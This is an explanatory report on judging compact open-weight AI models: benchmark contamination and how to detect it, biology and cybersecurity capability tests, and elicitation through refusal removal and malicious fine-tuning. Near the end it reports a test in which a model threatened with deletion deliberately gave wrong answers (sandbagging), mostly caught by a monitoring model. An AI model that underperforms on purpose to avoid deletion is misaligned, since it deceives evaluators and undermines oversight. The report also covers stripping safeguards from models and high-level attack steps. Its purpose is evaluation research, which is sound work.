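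The clean copy averaged 38.4% on the six tests, and the contaminated copy averaged 47.2%. On GPQA Diamond, the clean copy scored 40.3% and the contaminated copy 49.6%, even though only half of the questions had leaked.

The researchers rated each detection method by how well it separated the leaked questions from the rest, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The best method reached 89%. It compares the model's confidence with that of another model trained on similar data. A simpler method that uses only the model's own confidence reached 75%.

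Next, the researchers gave the contaminated copy some reinforcement learning on clean problems. The two methods fell to 80% and 61%, and with longer training the simpler one did little better than chance. But the model kept most of its advantage, averaging 45.6% against 40.5% for a clean copy given the same reinforcement learning. The methods probably got worse because reinforcement learning made the model more confident about all of its answers, including those to questions it had never seen, which shrank the difference they look for. The researchers traced most of this effect to clipping, a common way to limit how much a single training step can change the model.

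Contaminating a finished 8-billion-parameter reasoning model as the last step of training raised its average score from 48.4% to 60.1%, and nearly all of the detection methods performed close to chance. Three other models gained between 3 and 9 points. A developer could therefore inflate a small model's scores considerably and leave little evidence. If these methods find no contamination in the example model, which has probably had a lot of reinforcement learning, that is very weak evidence that its score is clean.

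### Reworded and newly written questions

An assessor can check for memorisation by testing the model on questions it hasn't seen. The easiest way is to reword the existing questions or change the order of the answer options. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues went further and wrote a new set of school mathematics problems, GSM1k, to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Some model families did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about as well on both.

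MaxxBench, a recent test by Lo and Lo, does something similar for software work. It takes 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changes their requirements or starting code, such as by asking for file names in lowercase. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the modified ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

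These drops are consistent with tuning to the benchmark, but the modified tasks may also be harder. An assessor can separate the two explanations by testing a model that can't have trained on the original tasks, such as one released before they were published. If that model's score drops just as much, the new tasks are harder. The assessor also needs plenty of questions. With the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 200 new ones, a drop of less than about 8 points from a score of 80% could be chance. For scores near 50%, the margin is almost 10 points. The contaminated Qwen model had gained 9 points on GPQA Diamond and scored about 50%, so this check could easily have missed the contamination.

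Sometimes a model's output during a benchmark reveals that it already knew about the hidden tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23% of its attempts, K3.1 Pro stated rules that existed only in the benchmark's hidden grading tests, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule.

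In a smaller replication, the newer model's output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older model. On a task that asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, the model's output listed the vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. This is weak evidence by itself, because any harmony textbook gives the standard vocal ranges. A good guess is an unlikely explanation, however, when a model follows a rule that the instructions contradict. The model's coding may therefore be further behind the frontier than its Terminal-Bench score suggests.

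### Held-out tests

A held-out test uses questions that the developer didn't have when training the model, either because they were private or because they were written after training ended. Open weights make such a test easier to arrange. The published weights don't change, so any question written after their release is certain to be new to that version of the model. Evaluators can also run a small model on their own computer, so private questions never reach the developer or a hosting company.

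Contamination can still raise the score on a held-out test. Godey and colleagues continued training their models on a mixture that deliberately included the test sets of common benchmarks, and named the results Garlic. The average score of the 24-billion-parameter model on nine tests rose from 65.9% to 81.1%, close to the 82.3% of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They then gave the 8-billion-parameter Garlic models four tests that they had left out of the mixture:

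| Test left out of the mixture | Before | Garlic versions |
|---|---|---|
| CareQA (healthcare knowledge) | 39.4% | 54.8 to 56.3% |
| PROST (physical reasoning) | 32.8% | 33.1 to 36.3% |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 74.0% | 74.1 to 75.0% |
| ANLI (judging whether one statement follows from another) | 40.5% | 39.8 to 41.2% |

The model may have gained as much as 17 points on CareQA, a large improvement, because it learned some medicine from the leaked tests, several of which contain exam questions. In that case the improvement is real. But it may instead have got better at answering multiple-choice questions in general, and then an assessor who relied on CareQA would overrate its medical ability. The results don't show which happened, but a held-out test in a different format, such as open questions, could help to distinguish them.

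A careful reader might also notice that the contaminated models' stories became somewhat less coherent and original. When test data made up more than 75% of the mixture, the models memorised the tests, and their scores collapsed if the prompt's formatting differed even slightly from the training version. Below that level, the models never got perfect scores, even after hundreds of passes over the test questions, so a few wrong answers don't show that a model hasn't seen the test.

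### Public and private benchmarks

Open models lag further behind closed models on private tests than on public ones, as we would expect if open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 reached a given score 4 to 6 months after closed models on the public tests and 8 to 10 months after on the private tests. These estimates come from setting score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 points, and measuring the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one.

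Tuning probably explains part of the difference, but there are several other possible explanations:

- The private benchmarks test different abilities. The lag was longest for reasoning tests, and all three of these were private, so the data can't separate the effect of privacy from the effect of the subject.
- To keep private questions away from developers, evaluators often run open models through other hosting companies. If a company sets a model up badly, it will score lower than it should.
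- OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. Any advantage from this would have let closed models pass the thresholds earlier, which makes the lag look longer.
- Evaluators test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass a threshold early by luck.

Many scores on the public tests also come from developers, who choose their own settings, so we can't attribute the whole difference of about four months to tuning. But an assessor who knows only a model's public scores should assume that the model is further behind than they suggest. Raschka's lag of 93 days and Epoch's estimate for consumer hardware both rely heavily on public benchmarks. Raschka's figure and the lags on the 17 benchmarks are for the best open models of any size, not for compact ones.

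### Comparing scores across subjects

Finally, the assessor can look for inconsistent scores, because leaks can affect some tests much more than others. ERNIE's leaks included over a third of the GPQA questions but none of those in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. If a model does far better on one test than on others that need similar skills, the assessor should search that test for leaks first. Qwen3-30B-A3B trailed GPT-5 by similar margins on GPQA Diamond and the newer Encyclo-K, which is some reassurance that its GPQA score wasn't badly inflated.

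Some unevenness in benchmark scores is normal. Compact models tend to be much better at reasoning than at recalling obscure facts, so the example model could score 80% on GPQA Diamond and still do badly on Li's factual questions without contamination. Scores may also be uneven because an honest developer concentrated on a few subjects. A model tuned to every popular benchmark, however, may have even scores.

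Scores for single subjects are also imprecise. Only 19 of the GPQA Diamond questions are about biology, so a score of 80% on them would have a margin of error of 18 points. An assessor worried about biological weapons can learn very little from the example model's overall score, even if that score is genuine.

### Why an inflated score is not reassuring

A model whose scores are inflated by contamination can still be very capable, so contamination alone doesn't show that it is harmless. Kimi K3.1 Pro lost almost 16 points on the modified software tasks and still solved 68% of them. If the example model's 80% on GPQA Diamond were really 70%, it would still be far ahead of GPT-4o, which scored 49%.

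Training that inflates a score can also teach a model something useful. If a developer trained a model on leaked virology questions, its virology score would be unreliable, but the model might still have learned virology from them, much as the Garlic models may have learned medicine. A model with only a narrow skill can also be a risk. One that is good only at finding weaknesses in computer networks would have a poor average score but could be very useful to an attacker.

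The six checks can therefore change how much an assessor believes a claim about general ability, but they can't replace tests of dangerous skills. Those tests need the same checks, since their questions can leak too. Underestimating a model's dangerous skills is a worse mistake than overestimating them, so if the example model did well on a virology test whose questions had leaked, the assessor should repeat the test with new questions before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

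## Testing for dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity

General benchmark scores can't show whether the example model could help with an attack, so an assessor needs tests built around particular harms and the skills needed to cause them.

### From a feared harm to a test

Before testing a model, an assessor has to name the actor, list the steps the actor would have to complete, and find the step that currently stops the actor, because "Could this model help a terrorist?" is too vague to test. The test should then measure the skill a model would have to supply to get the actor past that step.

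Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) evaluates a compact model, Code World Model (CWM), which is an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters. Meta tested it against outcomes that the company had defined in advance. One is the automated takeover of a corporate network that follows good security practice. In biology and chemistry, Meta separates the spread of medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill from the spread of high-impact weapons to highly skilled people. The actor's skill matters because a novice may never master routine laboratory technique, while a trained virologist needs no help with it.

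The table breaks down two feared harms in this way:

| | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A novice with a basic scientific background | A criminal group without expert programmers |
| Steps | Acquire an agent, produce it, process it for use | Find a flaw, build a working attack, move through the network |
| What stops them now | Experiments fail and they can't tell why | They can't find a flaw that nobody has fixed |
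| Skill the model would supply | Troubleshooting laboratory work | Finding flaws in unfamiliar code |
| Possible test | Questions about failed experiments, then a supervised trial with novices | A search through a large program that has a known flaw |

Tests need to cover the hardest steps of an attack, because a model could greatly improve someone's skill at an easy step while hardly changing the risk. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker has an 80% chance of completing each of the first four and a 5% chance of completing the last. (These figures are invented, and real steps are not independent.) The chance of completing all five is 0.8⁴ × 0.05, or about 2%. A model that made one of the easy steps certain would raise this to 2.6%, while one that raised the hard step from 5% to 50% would raise it to about 20%.

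Evaluators also have to avoid writing test questions that would help someone carry out an attack. Meta asked outside experts to identify the laboratory work that someone would need to do to acquire, produce and process dangerous agents. The experts then replaced those agents with less harmful "proxy" agents with similar properties, and wrote questions about the practical difficulties of working with them. Using proxies makes the test safer to run, but it assumes that a model's skill with the proxy carries over to the dangerous agent.

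### What a pass and a fail are worth

Most of these tests are much easier than causing the harm. Explaining why an experiment failed, for instance, is easier than carrying out months of experiments. A model that can't do the easier task is very unlikely to manage the harder one, but a model that can may still lack everything else the attack requires. Failing a well-run easy test is therefore stronger evidence that a model can't cause the harm than passing is that it can.

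Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and expects 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones to pass the test. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. If it fails, the chance falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%.

This works only if the test lets the model show what it can do. If a fault in the set-up caused 40% of the models that should have passed to fail, a fail would lower the estimate only from 50% to 40%. Such faults are common and often trivial. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, with 12 other open models. Some of the models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and the marking software would have counted their answers as missing if Reflection AI hadn't corrected for it. Meta found that its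 model CWM did better on written biology questions without a system prompt, the standing instructions that normally precede a user's question.

A model can also fail a test because it declines to attempt the task. In Meta's hacking tests, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice about how to solve a problem instead of solving it. Meta suspects that safety training caused this. If so, the low score partly reflects a safeguard that users can remove.

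A very hard test, by contrast, is informative mainly when a model passes it. If a model broke into a realistic, well-defended network by itself, nobody would need an easier test to show that it could hack. But many dangerous models might fail such a test, so a fail would prove little.

### What the biology tests measure

The most widely used biology tests come from SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that traditional exam-style questions miss a major part of successful laboratory work, which is finding out why an experiment went wrong. Four of its tests appear often in developers' reports:

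- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical virology, especially troubleshooting. It leaves out overtly hazardous material.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions about ordinary techniques that any molecular biology laboratory uses.
- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions about working with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse.
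- World-Class Biology has 96 questions that require rare expert knowledge. Models answer in their own words, and graders mark the answers against a list of required points and serious errors.

In the usual version of the first three tests, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others. Four statements allow 2⁴ = 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so a random guess is rarely right. This scoring also makes small differences in skill look large. Someone who judged each of six statements correctly 83% of the time would get about 33% of the questions right, since 0.83⁶ ≈ 0.33. At 90% accuracy per statement, they would get about 53%.

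A model's scores on the same material can vary widely with the question format. On Meta's own test of laboratory knowledge, CWM scored 69.5% on questions with a single correct answer and 28.7% on questions with several. To interpret a model's score, an assessor needs to know the test's format and how experts scored on it.

To set the expert baselines, SecureBio has biologists answer questions from the tests, often only those in their own specialism. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own sub-areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions in their specialism. The expert figures for the MBCT and HPCT are about 33% and 31%. These baselines probably favour the experts, who skip unfamiliar questions while the models answer everything. Some baselines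 are also based on few answers. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the one expert who beat it on World-Class Biology had answered only two questions.

Protocol-troubleshooting tests measure whether a model can find or correct mistakes in written laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA uses published procedures with steps changed or removed. The model reads what went wrong in the experiment and chooses the correction from a list. BioLP-Bench is harder because it has no answer options. The model has to find the one mistake that would ruin the experiment and ignore harmless changes. CWM scored 17.7% on BioLP-Bench, and gpt-oss-120b scored 25.0%.

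SecureBio's ABC-Bench gives models software tools and multi-step tasks, such as designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could join. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models do best on well-documented tasks that consist mostly of coding, where they beat experts. A person who can check the result and try again gets more out of a model than its average score suggests. Beam succeeded in 82% of its completed attempts at designing fragments, but when Reflection AI gave it three attempts at each of ten targets, it solved every target at least once.

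Refusals can hide ability in biology too. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the HPCT questions. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of its attempts at one ABC-Bench task, but usually submitted a partially correct answer anyway. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* therefore also covers a "railfree" version, which helps with everything. Evaluators of an open-weight model also need a railfree version.

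### How compact models score

These tests have been run on several compact models from 2026. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model, it compared the model with two others of similar size. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces Meta's results. The last row below, from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), shows the models' scores on a combined index of general benchmarks.

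| | Gemma 4 31B | Muse Glimmer 30B | Qwen3.6 27B | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 43.5% | 37.0% | 33.7% | about 22% |
| HPCT | 54.0% | 52.3% | 48.7% | 31% |
| MBCT | 50.6% | 41.5% | 45.9% | 33% |
| ProtocolQA | 75.8% | 80.2% | 69.1% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 83.5% | 84.2% | – |
| General index | 30 | 35 | 38 | – |

All three models beat the expert baselines on SecureBio's tests, but their general scores were a poor guide to how they ranked. Qwen scored highest on the index and Gemma lowest, while the order was reversed on the VCT and HPCT. Their GPQA Diamond scores were within about two points of each other, but their VCT scores were almost ten points apart. The reversal is limited evidence because it involves only three models, and a score near 50% on the HPCT's 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points. Still, anyone who had used the index to decide which model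 needed the closest biological testing would have chosen Qwen, which scored lowest of the three on both the VCT and HPCT.

Size is also a poor guide to capability. CWM is slightly larger than Gemma 4 31B but scored 23.8% on the VCT, 31.2% on the HPCT and 32.7% on the MBCT, about 18 to 23 points below Gemma. Meta trained CWM specifically for code, which may explain the gap. Kimi K3 has roughly 90 times as many parameters as Gemma but scored only 4.5 to 8.3 points higher on the same three tests. Meta found that Muse Glimmer was weaker than larger open models and concluded that it was "unlikely to materially enable new threats".

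These comparisons leave out gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. *BioTIER* (2026) includes it, but measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, not how useful its help would be. When a developer's comparison leaves out a model, the first place to look is the public dashboard where SecureBio publishes all of its model scores.

### Whether novices can use the help

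A novice who asks a model for help has to describe the problem, recognise a bad answer and do the work by hand. Written questions don't test these skills, so the most direct test is to give a model to some novices and not to others, then compare how well they do.

A randomised trial with 153 novices tested whether language models help people do laboratory work, using harmless tasks. Of the participants with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Each group had about 76 people, so these percentages represent four and five people respectively.

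The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices to finish, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed an effect. The margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 percentage points, though the usual formula is only approximate for numbers this small. The true effect could be anything from a large reduction in success to almost a doubling. A longer trial or an easier sequence would have given more people the chance to finish and made a real difference easier to see.

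The participants also used models from mid-2025, so the result doesn't cover the stronger ones released since. It may be more relevant to compact models, which lag behind the frontier. Gemma 4 31B scored 43.5% on the VCT, almost the same as the 43.8% scored by o3, a leading model of early 2025. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, and compact models have probably improved more at some skills than at others. But if the best models of mid-2025 gave novices little help in the laboratory, a compact model with similar virology skills may not give much either, and the trial is some evidence for that. The trial would offer almost no reassurance about a compact model that scored far above o3.

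Reflection AI ran a smaller trial with newer models but no laboratory work. Twenty people without a scientific education each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten could use Beam and ten could use Kimi K3. An expert marked the plans, and seventeen scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

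Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group working without a model. It could only compare the two models, and twenty people were too few even for that. The person who scored 56 points is also a reason for concern, because a developer worried about rare attackers should consider the best result as well as the median. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%.

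### Parts of a cyberattack

In cybersecurity, evaluators can safely test a whole attack on a simulated network and see how far a model gets before it fails. Meta tested CWM on ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a website where people learn to break into computers. It told the model what kinds of flaw each machine had and which intermediate steps to take. If the model failed at a step, Meta gave it the result and let it continue. CWM completed 41% of the intermediate steps on average, but it didn't take over any of the ten machines.

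We should expect this gap between success on individual steps and success on the whole task. If a machine required six independent steps and the model had a 41% chance at each, it would complete all six about 0.5% of the time (0.41⁶). Improvements at each step compound, so at 80% per step the model would complete all six about 26% of the time.

CWM's failure is fairly good evidence of weakness, because Meta gave it a lot of help. But Meta allowed it only 15 minutes per attempt and two basic tools. The sample of ten machines was also small, so a model that could take control of 26% of such machines would still fail on all ten about one time in twenty. Meta also didn't fine-tune CWM to bring out harmful abilities, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models.

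The same test would probably be less reassuring for newer compact models, which are better at coding. Muse Glimmer solved 51.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Qwen3.6 27B solved 60.7%. Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's cyber rating without a separate test, reasoning that the model is broadly weaker than the larger Muse Spark 1.0, which Meta had rated as moderate risk. The inference is a sensible first guess because Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, but it isn't a substitute for testing, since the biology results show that a model with a lower general score can be better at a dangerous skill.

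### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners but did not release to the public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes how the model works with little human guidance. Given a short instruction and access to a program, it reads the code, tests possible weaknesses, and produces a report with a working attack. Anthropic publicised several flaws the model had found, including a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, another operating system.

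In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested how well small, cheap models could find security flaws. He showed eight models the short block of code that contained the flaw, with some background about where its input came from. Each model had to say in a single response, without tools, whether the code was secure. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which has only 3.6 billion active parameters.

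The OpenBSD flaw requires a longer chain of reasoning about arithmetic, which only gpt-oss-120b worked out in full. The much larger Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Two days after publishing these results, Fort added a test that a reader had suggested, to see if the models would recognise the repaired FreeBSD function as safe. Most still reported a flaw. The table shows the results for three compact models and gpt-oss-120b, along with those from an older test in which a short piece of harmless code looks dangerous.

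| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Called the repaired code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Called the harmless code safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 runs | C | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ | No |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F | 3 of 4 runs |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 | A+ | No |

Fort calls this pattern "jagged", because the best model on one task can be among the worst on the next. Qwen3 32B rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but the flawed OpenBSD code as robust. Each column of the table covers a single piece of code, so the rankings could easily change with other examples. Still, the results make it hard to infer a model's skill at one security task from its skill at another.

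Fort argues more broadly that the advantage in this work comes more from the system around a model and the expertise built into it than from the model. The main objection is that he had already done the hardest part of the search, because the models saw only the function with the flaw, while a real program can have millions of lines of code. In many tests, Fort also gave hints, such as what kind of error to consider. He acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve searching by themselves.

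The models also didn't produce working attacks. When Fort asked them how they would overcome a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had faced, none proposed the solution it had used. Several suggested other approaches that he thought plausible, but nobody tested them. The experiment shows that small models can do part of the reasoning behind an attack, but it doesn't show whether they can complete one.

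Fort has a commercial interest in the finding that the system matters more than the model. He is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which finds and repairs software flaws with its own system, using models from several developers. However, he published the models' full responses and added the test on repaired code, even though most of the models did poorly on it.

### Why false alarms matter

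A program that answered "flawed" to every question would also have found the FreeBSD flaw every time. To judge how likely a model's warning is to be correct, we need to know its false-alarm rate and the proportion of code that is flawed.

Suppose one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model always detects it but wrongly flags 5% of sound functions. The model would flag the one flawed function and 999 × 0.05 ≈ 50 sound ones. Only one of the 51 flags, or about 2%, would be correct, even though the model classified 95% of the functions correctly.

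In Fort's test on repaired code, seven models raised false alarms in 13 of 19 runs (68%). At that rate, a search of 1,000 functions would produce about 680 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the repaired function was almost identical to the flawed one and Fort's prompt encouraged the models to look for problems. Still, a test that contains only flawed code can't detect false alarms like these, so it can make a model look far more useful than it is.

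A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it kept the real flaw and wrongly accepted 5% of the false alarms, 50 of them would shrink to two or three. This works less well if the same model does both checks, since it may repeat its mistake. Running the code is more reliable because it shows whether a proposed attack works.

False alarms waste time for both attackers and defenders, but they may hinder a skilled attacker less. An attacker who needs only one way in can skip unpromising flags and stop at the first real flaw. A defender has to consider every flag, and the maintainers of popular software already receive many worthless reports. A novice attacker, however, may be unable to tell which of the 51 flags is real. An assessor should therefore ask whether the model can check its own findings with tools that the attacker would have.

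### Searching a whole program

AISLE soon responded to the objection about the search. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model. One request produces background notes on the file, another looks for flaws, and several more rounds try to remove false alarms. The model can search the rest of the code for particular words, but it can't run anything or choose where to look next.

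Fort first tried six models on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. In three runs each, gpt-oss-120b found the flaw every time, gpt-oss-20b twice, and Qwen3 32B once. On the repaired file, gpt-oss-20b never reported the old flaw, although it had done so every time it saw the repaired function without the scanner. The scanner seems to have made a weak model considerably more reliable. But the comparison covers only that flaw, so it doesn't show how many other false alarms the model raised about the file.

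The scanner then went through about 35,000 files, or 7.5 million lines, in the core of FreeBSD in ten hours. All of Fort's scans and tests that weekend cost under $100. Hundreds of reported flaws passed the automatic checks. Fort sorted them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with the help of coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the project's security team began to investigate another that had apparently been in the code for about 26 years.

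The full search answers the objection much better than the first experiment did, because nobody told the scanner which files mattered. But Fort ran that search with gpt-5.4-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI. He tested the open-weight models only on individual files that he already knew contained flaws. The people and stronger assistants who did the final review also supplied some of the skill. When he tried the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in the encryption software OpenSSL, it reliably detected only a handful.

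A small open-weight model could quite likely do useful work in a search of this kind, since gpt-oss-20b did about as well as gpt-5.4-nano on the individual files. The results don't show that such a model could find a serious flaw and turn it into a working attack without expert help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the gap between closed and open models' cyber abilities as giving defenders time to prepare.

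### Does security skill peak at a middle size?

In *Condensing Law of Security Information* (November 2026), Tan, Cui and colleagues argue that models get better at security tasks as they grow, but only up to a certain size, after which they get worse. If this were true, a compact model could be more dangerous than a much larger one simply because of its size.

Their reasoning starts from the way language models complete familiar patterns. An attack often consists of something slightly abnormal, such as a strange string of characters in a web request. A large model knows so much about normal text that it may in effect correct the abnormality before the later stages of processing can use it. Tan and colleagues express this as a product:

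usable security information = K × R

K is how much the model has learned about normal data, and R is the share of the information about the attack that remains inside the model. They argue that K rises with model size and R falls, so their product should peak at a medium size.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed this formula rather than derived it. Even if we accept the formula, it doesn't imply a peak. If K rose from 1 to 2 to 3 while R fell from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7, the product would be 0.9, then 1.6, then 2.1, and the largest model would still be the best. Tan and colleagues get a peak by multiplying a minimum for K by a maximum for R. But if we know only that K is at least 2 and R is at most 0.5, their product could be more or less than 1.

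The experiments don't make up for this. In one, the researchers compared how Pythia, a family of research models, internally represents normal and malicious web requests. The average representations of the two were closer together in larger models. This fits their theory, but two groups can have similar averages and still be easy to tell apart if each group varies little.

In the other experiment, the researchers plotted the scores of 12 models on one security benchmark against size, and the mid-sized models scored best. The models came from different developers and also differed in age, training data and methods, any of which could produce such a pattern by chance. One of them, StarCore, had extra training for security, and the researchers fitted it separately. It beat larger models, which suggests that training can matter more than size. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell if code,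 network traffic and records are safe, and a model could be good at that but bad at attacking.

This claim isn't a reason to raise or lower the example model's risk rating. Finding out whether there is a peak would require running several security tasks on modern models that differ only in size.

### Testing parts and wholes, and recording the hints

Whole-task tests show what a model can do by itself at the time of the test, while tests on parts of a task show what it could contribute if a person or software system did the rest. An assessor of an open-weight model needs both, because other people can add such a system after release.

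The assessor can connect the two by giving the model the same problems with different amounts of help. Here are some invented results for the example model on 20 known software flaws:

| What the model receives | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| The flawed function and a hint about the kind of error | 18 of 20 |
| The flawed function alone | 13 of 20 |
| The whole file | 6 of 20 |
| The whole program | 0 of 20 |

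Together, the rows suggest that the model is good at recognising flaws and bad at finding them. Reporting only the first row would make it look like an expert, while reporting only the last would make it look harmless. The assessor should repeat each test with repaired versions of the code to measure false alarms. They should also treat the zero in the last row with some caution, because a model that could find 14% of such flaws would still miss all 20 about one time in twenty.

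The same approach works in biology. An assessor could test the model on single troubleshooting questions, then on complete plans, and then with novices doing harmless laboratory work. At every level, the assessor should record the exact prompts, hints, tools, time allowed, number of attempts and any human corrections. If a new tool later automates what a hint did in the test, the assessor can look up how the model performed with that hint instead of repeating the test.

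## Measuring the most a determined misuser could get from the model

Most tests of an open-weight model use the version its developer released, but anyone with the weights can train the model further, connect it to other software and let it attempt the same task hundreds of times. A score for the released version is therefore only a lower bound on what a misuser could get from the model. To estimate how much more the model could do, evaluators use elicitation, which means trying to bring out its best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training.

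A released model can score far lower on a test of dangerous capabilities than it would after a misuser trained it further. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In one test, human experts score roughly 20% on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, the copy outscored the experts.

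### Refusals hide ability

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to help, not how good its help would be. The benchmark *BioTIER* counts any substantive answer to a dangerous request as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is wrong. When Reflection AI ran it on 13 open models, its own model, Beam, refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, the second-highest rate. Beam also had the highest score of the 13 on SecureBio's HPCT, at 61%, though four other models came within a point of it. Someone judging by refusals alone would have ranked Beam among the least dangerous of these models, even though it was also among the most knowledgeable.

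Many refusals don't come from the model. *CyberDualEval* (2026), which measures help with cyberattacks, recorded 5,614 refusals for closed models. In 99.5% of them, the provider's content filter stopped the answer or the provider switched to another model. An evaluator who reaches an open-weight model through a hosting company can mistake the host's filter for the model's behaviour. All ten refusals the benchmark recorded for the open-weight MiMo V2.6 Pro came from the host.

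Suppose the example model faces 100 questions about working with pathogens. It refuses 40, answers 60 and gets 30 right. Its score is 30%, but half of its answers are right. If the refused questions are about as hard as the others, a version that never refused would score about 50%. If they are much easier or harder, that version could score anything from 30% to 70%. The assessor can narrow this range only by testing a version that answers everything.

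Refusals are easy to notice, but a model can also give wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly, which evaluators call sandbagging. Reflection AI tried to provoke this by telling models that having advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion. Beam then gave wrong answers often enough for the researchers to study, although another model monitoring its output could usually detect them.

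### Deciding how hard to try

An assessor can't test every possible alteration, so they have to decide whose efforts to imitate. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe four kinds of actor:

- Ordinary users run models as they find them, perhaps with bypass tools that others have published.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine.
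- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer.

Tse and colleagues recommend judging a model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, because if a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users only have to download it. This is a good reason to test an altered version even if the feared misuser is a novice, though a novice may not get as much out of that version as the team would.

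The assessor then has to choose the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of further training. A model with a web browser may do much better than one without. Extra attempts are easy for some crimes and risky for others. Further training can remove refusals and teach the model new skills.

Deciding when to stop is harder. Training a model for too long on practice tasks can make it worse at new ones, so evaluators set some tasks aside and stop when the score on those no longer improves. OpenAI used Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, this way. But assessors have no similar test for when to stop looking for better methods, since the next one might always work. A reasonable rule is to stop when the assumed actor would have run out of money, or when several different methods have each added little. If the scores are still rising at that point, the assessor should report the result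 as another lower bound.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI published its study in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Wallace and colleagues used a method they call malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which evaluators train a model further to estimate what a determined misuser could get from it. They imagined a misuser with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This person could not create a model as good as gpt-oss-120b from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

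The researchers used reinforcement learning with the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They first made a version that almost never refused unsafe requests while keeping its general abilities. They also trained one copy to do as well as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They described the training only in outline and did not release the altered weights.

They mainly compared the model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold in both fields. In biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what a misuser might get by tricking the public version. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

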